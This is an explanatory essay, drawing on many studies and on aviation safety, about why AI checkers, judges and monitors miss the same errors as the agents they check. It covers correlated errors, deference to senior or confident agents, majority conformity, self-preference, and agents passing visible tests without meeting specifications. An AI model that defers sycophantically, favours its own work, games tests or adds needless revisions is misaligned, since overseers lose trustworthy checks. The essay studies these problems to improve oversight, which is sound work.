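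The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from TeamBench's, compared the answers of over 350 models. In Stanford's HELM, a public collection of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second collection, from the AI company Hugging Face, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

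Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick those. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face questions, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5. The most accurate models thus tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

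Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A developer who paired these models for diversity would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong. They don't measure how often that happens, so they are not the error correlations in the joint-miss formula. They matter most when two models answer separately and a person reviews only the disagreements, because that person would see a case where the models give different wrong doses for a drug but not one where both give the same wrong dose.

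Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for marking the other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking correct answers as wrong when its own were different. Replacing a checker with a less capable one from another company can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

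Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, adjusting for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

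In one study, nine judge models marked written answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. Some of the effect might come from judges favouring a familiar style of writing, which is a different problem from making the same mistakes.

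Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more accurate. Harder questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models current in early 2025, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in today's agents.

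### Why changing families removed so few shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested directly whether pairing models from different families reduces false agreement, defined as the share of false claims that both models accept. They used 15 models from five families. They examined the models' yes-or-no answers and also used probes built in two ways. Probes are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true.

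| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell by less than one point with one probe and rose slightly with the other.

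The joint-miss formula explains why the benefit was small. The probes accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, and two independent judges with that error rate would both accept 4 per cent of them. Lowering the correlation reduces only the joint misses above that 4 per cent, and a drop from 0.36 to 0.26 removes a little over a quarter of this excess.

The slight rise with the logistic probe came from a difference in accuracy. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4 per cent both within and across families. The drop in correlation is also somewhat uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size, though few pairs remained.

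Switching to a different model family could matter more for checkers that make far fewer errors. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate judges, using the correlations measured with the mass-mean probe.

| False claims each judge accepts | Both accept if r = 0.36 | Both accept if r = 0.26 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.036% | 0.026% | 28% |

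When errors are rare, nearly all false agreement comes from correlation, so lowering the correlation reduces false agreement almost proportionally. A 27 per cent cut would be worthwhile if a single missed error could do serious harm. In the 1 per cent row, however, the advantage disappears if the new checker accepts nearly twice as many false claims as the old one.

The figures in the table also depend on the correlations staying the same at lower error rates, which nobody has shown. If Goel's trend holds, two very accurate models from different families may have more correlated errors than the models Gorbett tested, and the difference between using a checker from the same family and one from another family could shrink.

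False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, varying much more than the family averages did. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy and shared error for the particular pair, on claims like those it will judge. On average, the second probe disagreed with the better probe on only about two-fifths of the better probe's errors.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

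Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made an error, even if the person checking doesn't know which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

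Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so the check cannot prove a shared error. If both models do this, the check cannot distinguish their answers from those of two correct models.

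In the online shop, a developer could ask two checkers separately whether the new code can charge a customer twice and whether it always prevents a double charge. Checkers that answer yes to both questions contradict themselves. But if both wrongly believe that the slow connection caused the double charges, they may consistently say the fix works. The method can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding like this, which is the kind of error a second checker is most needed to catch.

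On most of the datasets, the models contradicted themselves in their yes-or-no answers for a large majority of shared errors, partly because they tended to answer yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this tendency, the check revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. Finding few contradictions is therefore not reassuring, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

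The paired claims must also contradict each other. If both could be true, a model that accepts both may not have made an error.

### Two reviews of the same work

Judging whether a claim is true is simpler than reviewing a document, where the reviewer must also find what to question. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* used the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review* to compare pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the pieces, together found 64 of the errors, or 42.7 per cent. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7 per cent.

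Much of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of using a different model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its single review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where all the reviews had worked, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT pair found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

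The two models found partly different errors. In the mixed pair, both found 35 errors, only Claude found 21, only GPT-5.4 found 29, and neither found the remaining 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The counts give an error correlation of about 0.31, close to what Gorbett measured between probes on different model families. The misses may have overlapped because some errors were hard for any reviewer to find.

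Results also depended on the material. Claude did best on code, but all the reviewers from other companies beat it on technical documents. Using a different model did not make up for weaker ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored below a fresh Claude review overall.

Another model brings its own gaps in knowledge as well. Song attributed 187 of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 unmatched findings to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer said that some tool or feature belonging to Claude's world did not exist. (A keyword search did the classifying, and nobody checked it by hand.)

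The headline comparison also warrants caution because the result for any pair depends heavily on which runs it contains. The three single reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all the available runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent. According to Song's records, Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude is more likely than GPT-5.4 to overlook mistakes that Claude makes while trying to get the work right.

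Two models can have different strengths and still miss the same type of error completely. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts containing 145 known errors. Working from the text alone, one model found 36 per cent of the contradictions between numbers and the other found 1 per cent. A second model would have helped with those contradictions, but neither model found any of the trends that the manuscripts reported in the wrong direction.

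### Nine judges worth two votes

If one extra model catches only some of the errors, a developer might add several more and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had given it.

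The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Two judges with the same correlation count as about 1.4. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

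The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member. But finding the best judge requires some correct answers to test the judges on, so these results don't quite justify recommending a single judge.

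Here too, judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of the "errors" in this test may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and if the panel shared such a reading, that would make its errors look more correlated than they are. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the sentences where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. In a different test, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the panel was right 93 per cent of the time and was worth 2.0 votes.

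Samples of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. But Kohli drew the answers from a pool instead of following individual people, which would hide any tendency of two particular people, such as pilots with the same training, to make the same mistakes.

A majority vote is also a poor way to use a second checker when the aim is to stop errors. In the cockpit, one pilot's objection should be enough to make the crew look again. On Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine judges gave the same answer 319 times and were wrong in 29 of those cases. Nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The best single judge was wrong 282 times, so a developer who accepted only unanimous answers would let through about a tenth as many errors, but somebody would have to settle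 the other 681 cases.

### Judges that work differently

Kohli's nine judges were all language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-priced language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model writes no text and instead gives a probability for each permitted answer. All five models judged whether essays, chatbot replies and other texts met written criteria that people had already applied to the same texts.

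The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and much cheaper, but made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the language models had judged the texts on which each decision model was most confidently wrong. The language models repeated 96.0 per cent of these wrong verdicts for Jev and 86.5 per cent for the Decider. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50 and 48 per cent. More expensive language models did only slightly better.

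Those percentages apply to errors that looked right to a confident judge, which are likely to mislead other judges too. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated more than they would have if their errors were independent of Jev's, but the margin was smaller, between 9 and 34 percentage points on the sets with graded ratings.

The human ratings may also be partly responsible. When several people rated the same text, they usually disagreed about the items on which Jev was confidently wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark. All the judges worked from the same incomplete instructions, as the taxpayer and the accounting firm worked from the same incorrect record, so using a different judge can't correct for the missing conventions.

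Shared errors also limited the gain from combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, pairing Jev with low-priced language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The arrangement saved money, but the decision model's confident errors never reached the language model, which would have repeated most of them anyway.

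### Whether these results apply to long tasks

Almost all of these measurements come from fixed questions or short texts. A model monitoring an agent for hours has to select what to check, keep track of earlier steps and detect when something is missing. Its errors could overlap with the agent's either more or less than these measurements suggest.

The agent's and monitor's errors might overlap more because the monitor reads the agent's own account of its work, and a plausible explanation could mislead both. Gorbett's team expected errors to be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims, but did not test this. There might instead be less overlap because many errors in long tasks are slips rather than false beliefs. For example, an agent may leave out the test for a payment retry even after correctly identifying it as necessary. A monitor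 built on the same model could catch the omission if its only job is to look for that test.

Existing studies of agents support some caution about applying error rates measured in one setting to another. When Li used a judge's error rates on an older version of the coding agent to correct the judge's verdicts on a newer version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the new agent's failures were not like the old one's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried from one agent to another, and leaves testing how task length affects them for future work.

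Models that judge long tasks seem to share some weaknesses. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a long task on a computer, such as one involving many screens. All the main judges were worst at recognising harmful side effects, such as damage the agent did along the way. A developer who replaced one of these judges with another would still have had a checker that was weakest on side effects, though the two might have missed different cases.

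For monitor models, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that agreement depended more on the monitors' skill than on their model family, and that combining monitors helped less as they improved. Skilled monitors agree partly because they are both right, so more agreement does not by itself mean that they miss more of the same problems.

A direct test would apply the crossed design of models A and B to long tasks. Several agents would do the same work, and monitors from each agent's family would watch all of them. The researchers would compare how often related and unrelated monitors of similar skill missed the same errors. They would need many natural errors, because planted ones may not reflect what the agent misunderstands. They would also need to record whether each monitor saw the relevant evidence, because two monitors that never opened a file will both miss the fault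 in it, even if different companies made them.

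## Whether AI checkers defer to the agent they check

A checker agent can find a fault and still approve the work, just as a first officer can see a wrong reading and let the captain carry on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on delegation between AI agents, applies aviation's term "authority gradient" to these agents. It argues that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request partly because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are dealing with.

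A first officer may keep quiet for fear of harming their career or spending the rest of the trip with an offended captain. A model has no career to protect, so any deference must come from its training or its prompt. Deference is easier to study in models than in cockpits because researchers can delete one line about seniority and rerun the same case. They have studied three effects that could each lead a checker to approve bad work: deferring to an agent that seems senior or confident, going along with a majority, and rating its own or similar text too highly.

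### Deferring to a senior or confident agent

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed a clinical case along a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended the treatment that medical guidelines support. The third, in the role of a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan, which was right in all ten runs. Huang and colleagues then told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced but that authorities may be wrong, and the final plan was wrong in all ten runs.

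One remark about experience was enough to override a correct recommendation already in the chain. But all 20 runs used the same chain of roles, so the jump from none to all doesn't mean that such a remark always works. The fourth agent's instructions also limited it to procedural checks, which gave it little basis for defending the right plan.

Titles had a much smaller effect in a larger experiment. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. They then showed each model the answers of six invented colleagues and asked it to answer again. Three colleagues gave the right answer, and the others each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers when no colleague had a title, and 20.6 per cent when one had a title such as "team leader".

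As the number of colleagues with titles rose from one to five, the models switched to those colleagues' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Titles therefore did not help the models tell good advice from bad. However, the colleagues without titles always gave the opposing answer, so each added title also added a vote for the titled colleagues' answer, and the experiment can't separate the influence of rank from the influence of numbers.

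An agent may also win agreement by holding its position. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One spoke as a member of the general public and the other had a role such as judge, leader or expert. On one set of texts, GPT-4o in the public role agreed with the expert's opening verdict 50 per cent of the time at the start and 63 per cent after four turns. The agents with authority tended to hold their positions while the others shifted, but the others did not shift towards a neutral verdict. Choi and colleagues count any rise in agreement as authority bias, although two agents of equal standing might also converge as they talk.

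Models seem harder to mislead when they can look up the disputed fact. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models act as judges in real US Supreme Court cases. They planted a false statement about the case's history in one lawyer's argument but left the court record correct. The models repeated the falsehood as fact in only 2.9 per cent of 3,832 rulings, though they may have remembered some of the cases instead of checking the record. The study also did not test deference to a superior, because a judge outranks the lawyers.

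A ruling can avoid the lawyer's error without pointing it out. With an ordinary prompt, only 9 per cent of the rulings explicitly corrected the lawyer. The figure rose to 25 per cent when the prompt listed the judge's duties. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that routinely corrected the lawyer without this reminder, doing so in 53 per cent of its rulings.

### Going along with a majority

Some developers have several agents review the same work, then have another agent read the reviews and decide. Xie and colleagues tested this arrangement with 118 papers that a scientific conference had accepted or rejected. For each paper, three reviews made generic remarks and argued against the conference's decision, while a fourth supported it with specific points from the paper. An area-chair agent read everything and made a recommendation, and a program-chair agent made the final decision.

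The models acting as program chairs followed the generic majority in 48 per cent of cases, ranging from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3. Not all of this was conformity, because the models disagreed with the conference 31 per cent of the time when they read only the paper. The reviews added about 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made almost no difference, so the models were not simply averaging them.

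The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. This resembles the approvals in Kim and colleagues' TeamBench that repeated the Executor's claim, but the program chair may not have been deferring. Both chairs had the same paper and reviews, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently.

Qu et al. compared how easily a unanimous group of peers misleads a model with how easily it corrects one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 15.6 per cent when the peers were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7 per cent when the peers were divided.

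The comparison may overstate how hard correction is, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons for their answers, and reasons might have helped. Results varied greatly between models. When the group was unanimously wrong, Qwen2.5-7B changed 95.5 per cent of its correct answers, but Gemma-2-9B changed only 18.4 per cent.

Models that switched to a unanimous answer reported slightly less confidence than models that switched when the colleagues disagreed with each other. The models facing unanimity may have given way without being persuaded, like the Air Florida first officer who finally said "maybe it is", though a model's reported confidence is weak evidence.

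Conformity can also make models' errors more correlated. When all six colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched 56.8 per cent of their own wrong answers to that one, compared with 20.7 per cent when the colleagues were divided. Checkers that read one another's verdicts may therefore share more mistakes than they would if they worked alone.

The colleagues in Qu's study were only lines of text, but agents that actually discuss a question can go wrong in a similar way. In one example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents were split four to three on whether spiders approach people. By the third round they had reached a wrong consensus. One agent went from 63 per cent confidence in the right answer to 80 per cent confidence in the wrong one.

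Models also deferred more to a majority from their own group than to one from another group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.7 per cent when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. The effect was similar whether the groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, or the models were assigned to a meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green". When the labels described the participants as safety-aligned, without mentioning the model's own group, the rate was 19.6 per cent.

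In Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, one participant who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. A dissenter from the majority's own group had no such effect on the models in Soffer's study. When the majority came from the model's group and the dissenter from another, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. A developer who adds one checker from a different model family therefore can't assume that its objection will make the others reconsider.

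### Rating its own work too highly

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later researchers have questioned how much of this preference is bias, since a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of quality.

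*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often an LLM judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that this work attributed roughly 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

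Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each model, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same score.

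The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect.

AI judges of full written answers have clearly favoured their own, even without labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. Because all the judges ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

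The two studies may differ because the doctors' questions produced text with a style and medical content, while the story selections did not. A judge might favour familiar wording, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this because it found a stronger preference where judges recognised their own output. But a judge might also favour an answer because the judge would make the same medical choices again. Hiding the author's name would not remove that shared blind spot.

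Ansari's judges ranked answers and Chae's scored selections, so neither experiment shows how often self-preference would make a checker approve work that should fail.

### When discussion helps and checkers object too much

Models can gain from seeing other answers. In Qu's experiment, models shown a divided group in which the right answer had the most support corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong answers and changed 15.6 per cent of their correct ones to wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with half its answers right would end with about 59 per cent right. One that started with about two-thirds right would gain nothing, because it would have more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

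Some checkers also object too readily. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an earlier experiment by Song in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62 per cent without finding a larger share of the errors. A remedy for deference can also increase false alarms, so it needs testing on good work as well as bad.

### Remedies that resemble CRM

Hiding who did the work removes the effect of a label but not every preference. It would prevent the 0.4-point shift that Chae measured, and Huang's final plans were right when nobody described the clinician as experienced. But Ansari's judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced that preference slightly, by 0.09 places.

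Telling an agent to weigh the evidence can reduce conformity, but may also make it reject sound advice. Xie's more detailed prompt told the program chair to decide independently and to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes. With this prompt, the chair followed a generic majority 28 per cent of the time, down from 48 per cent. It also agreed less often with a majority that gave specific reasons and supported the conference's decision, down from 99 to 91 per cent of the time.

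Asking models to reason before answering reduced conformity but had a similar drawback. It halved conformity in Soffer's experiment, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. In Qu's, it reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned when the group unanimously gave a wrong one from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, counting runs with and without titles, but the models also accepted fewer good corrections. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider after answering, the models mostly went back to their first answers. The share of correct answers abandoned fell to 41.2 per cent, but the share of wrong answers corrected by a unanimous right group also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent.

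None of these prompts required a model to look at new evidence. A checker can write a page of reasoning without opening a file, so asking it for reasons is a weaker check than asking a pilot to read the number on a gauge.

A checker that answers first can still defer if it is allowed to revise its answer. Qu's models had all answered before they saw their colleagues' answers, but they still abandoned most of their correct answers when the colleagues unanimously gave a wrong one. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the colleagues' answers first, so it doesn't show whether answering first reduced deference. A developer could instead record the checker's first answer, which the doer's answer could not have influenced, and send any disagreement to a person or a test.

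*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes the closest test of a right to stop the work. Two kinds of AI team wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. In one, a manager agent could reject a colleague's work and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the other, the manager could only comment. A panel of five models rated the reports from the comment-only teams slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 compared with 4.62. The teams whose managers could reject work used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

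The managers ordered revisions in 32 of the 43 runs, although the first drafts were similar to the other teams' finished reports. The writer usually kept most of its draft and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports had no clear preference, so the harm to quality is less certain than the extra cost.

This was also a poor test of whether the power to reject work helps catch errors, because the reports had almost no errors. In 85 of the 86 reports, every technical specification from the product listing was correct. That power might be more valuable where the work is often wrong.

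The writers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so their compliance came from how the models respond to instructions. In this experiment, the writers deferred to the manager's authority as their checker and softened their claims without reconsidering their analysis. Agachan and colleagues suggest that revisions should be triggered by a failed check, such as a missing section or a claim that a tool can't verify, instead of by the manager's opinion. They have not yet tested that rule.

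## Checks by sensors and software tests

Agachan and colleagues propose a tool that triggers revisions. Such a tool checks the state of the work directly, so deference to a superior and memory of the usual answer don't affect its result. Aircraft warning systems and checklists connected to sensors work the same way, as do software tests. When these checks fail, it is often because someone designed them to check too little or to check the wrong thing.

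### How a takeoff warning works

A takeoff configuration warning system uses sensors to compare the positions of a few controls, typically the flaps, slats, trim and speed brakes, with stored limits. The warning does not sound while the aircraft taxis at low power. When a pilot pushes the thrust levers forward for takeoff, a horn or recorded voice sounds if any of these controls is outside its permitted range.

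A setting within that range may still be wrong for a particular takeoff. A warning that accepts every normal takeoff position would not have alerted the crew that calculated flaps 5 and then set flaps 1, because the system had no record of their calculation.

Even when the horn is correct, pilots also have to work out why it is sounding. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), a report to NASA, quotes a captain who was watching a light aircraft ahead during the takeoff run. The first officer felt the nose rising and adjusted the trim, which set off the horn because the trim was now outside the takeoff range. The captain did not know about the change and began to reduce power. The other two crew members told him that the trim had moved and that it was too late to stop, and the takeoff continued safely.

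Another weakness of a warning that sounds only when it detects a fault is that it also stays silent when it has lost power, as it had on Northwest 255. By contrast, the three green landing gear lights must come on to show that the wheels are locked, so a loss of power looks like a problem and prompts the crew to investigate.

Pilots can also lose a correct warning by clearing the screen. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot who left San Diego with two doors open. Before starting the engines, the pilot had erased all the messages on the alerting display as part of a fire-warning test, believing that those that still applied would reappear automatically. The crew had to recall them by hand, and did so only after somebody on the ground reported an open hatch and the cabin failed to pressurise.

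### Checklists connected to the aircraft

The simplest electronic checklist displays the items and marks the pilot's place. This prevents some skipped items, but the pilot can still mark an item as done without looking at the control. A sensing checklist also compares the control's position with the required one. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, a review of the research, calls an item "closed loop" if the aircraft can confirm it and "open loop" if it can't. A computer can detect the position of a flap lever, for example, but not whether the pilots have warned the cabin crew.

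On the Airbus A320 that Degani and Wiener described in 1990, a screen showed the critical items before takeoff and landing and removed each one once the crew had done it. Airbus had programmed only those two lists, and crews read the others from a paper card. Boeing's later checklist for the 777 covers both normal and emergency procedures. Boorman, a Boeing engineer, explains in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (2001) that an item checked by sensors does not turn green if the pilot selects the wrong switch. The "checklist complete" message appears only when every item is done. On Delta 1141, a pilot answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" with the flaps up, but that answer would not have turned a sensed item green.

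In 1982, Rouse, Rouse and Hammer compared a computerized sensing checklist with a paper one in a flight simulator, for both normal and emergency procedures. Degani and Wiener report that crews made significantly fewer errors with the computer but were significantly faster with paper. The researchers expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay. That seems plausible, since people in Rouse and Rouse's 1980 experiment had worked faster with a screen than with paper.

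Myers also reports that Boeing found 46 per cent fewer errors with its electronic checklist than with paper in an unpublished simulator study, and estimated that the most automated kind could have prevented 19 of the accidents between 1978 and 2001. That kind alerts the crew if they have not completed a checklist before a critical phase of flight, the reminder the Detroit crew needed. However, Boeing was assessing its own product, and the accident estimate required guessing how each crew would have used the checklist.

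### Whether crews stop looking

A sensing checklist could make pilots less careful if they rely on the computer instead of looking for themselves. Asaf Degani and Everett Palmer studied this in a NASA simulator with 12 two-pilot crews from one US airline. Segal, who used their video recordings, gives a detailed account.

Four crews had a paper checklist. Another four had an electronic list. The pilot touched each line, and the computer then checked the item and turned the line amber if it was not done. The last four had an automatic list. When the pilot called it up, every item the computer had found complete was already green, and the pilot had to deal only with the others. The computer could sense about 70 per cent of the items, so these crews could get through most of the list without looking at the controls.

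The last flight began with a bird strike just after takeoff from San Francisco. An engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and both engines lost power, the right one much more than the left. One of the four crews with paper checklists shut down the left engine, the healthier one. Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists made the same mistake. All 12 crews landed safely.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its display instead of the system itself. They thought working from memory had the same effect. The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft.

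The engine result is weak evidence by itself. If the type of checklist made no difference and six of the 12 crews were going to make the mistake anyway, one or none of them would be in the paper group about 27 per cent of the time. The count also combines the two electronic lists, although only one of them required pilots to touch every item. Moreover, an experienced pilot who watched from the cockpit gave the crews with the automatic list the highest average rating for checklists, procedures and aircraft handling. They scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for paper and 3.6 for the list that pilots had to touch.

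*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) is more cautious than the later paper and describes its findings as "evidence for a potential down-side" of fully automatic monitoring. The experiment makes it plausible that crews look less, but doesn't show how much less.

Even if pilots stopped looking, a reliable sensor could catch more errors than they did. Suppose a crew misses 1 wrong setting in 100, and a sensor independently misses 1 in 1,000. Together they would miss 1 in 100,000. If the crew relied on the sensor completely, the rate would rise to 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher than with both checks but ten times lower than with the crew alone. The danger is greater for items the computer can't sense, because nothing else would catch an error if the crew had lost the habit of looking. Myers notes that the FAA thinks crews may still need to call out some items so that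 both pilots know the state of the aircraft.

Automation can also make it harder for pilots to check each other. Segal points out that pilots learn a lot from seeing a colleague reach for a control, and that a compact touch screen may hide such movements. But watching a colleague takes attention. In one report that Segal quotes, a pilot was verifying the position of the captain's hand at each step of an engine shutdown. The crew flew past their intended airport and landed at the wrong one.

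### Tests that repeat the builder's misreading

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. In the online shop, a test could send the same payment twice over a slow connection and count the charges. If there are two, the test fails, even if the coding agent's note is convincing. The result depends on the program's behaviour, but somebody still has to choose the input and decide what result to expect.

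Sion and April explain how this can go wrong when the same agent writes the program and the tests. Suppose the shop requires that retrying a payment never charges the customer twice. The agent takes this to mean a retry during the same login session. It writes code that recognises such retries and a test that makes one. The test passes, but a customer whose login expires before the retry is charged twice. The code and the test share the agent's misreading of the requirement, so any number of further tests based on it would also pass.

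Sion and April's own experiment did not produce this failure; the builder understood its requirements but failed to test some of them. Sion and April cite other studies in which agents passed visible tests without meeting the specification. They suggest that their specifications may have been too precise, and their builder too capable, for a misreading.

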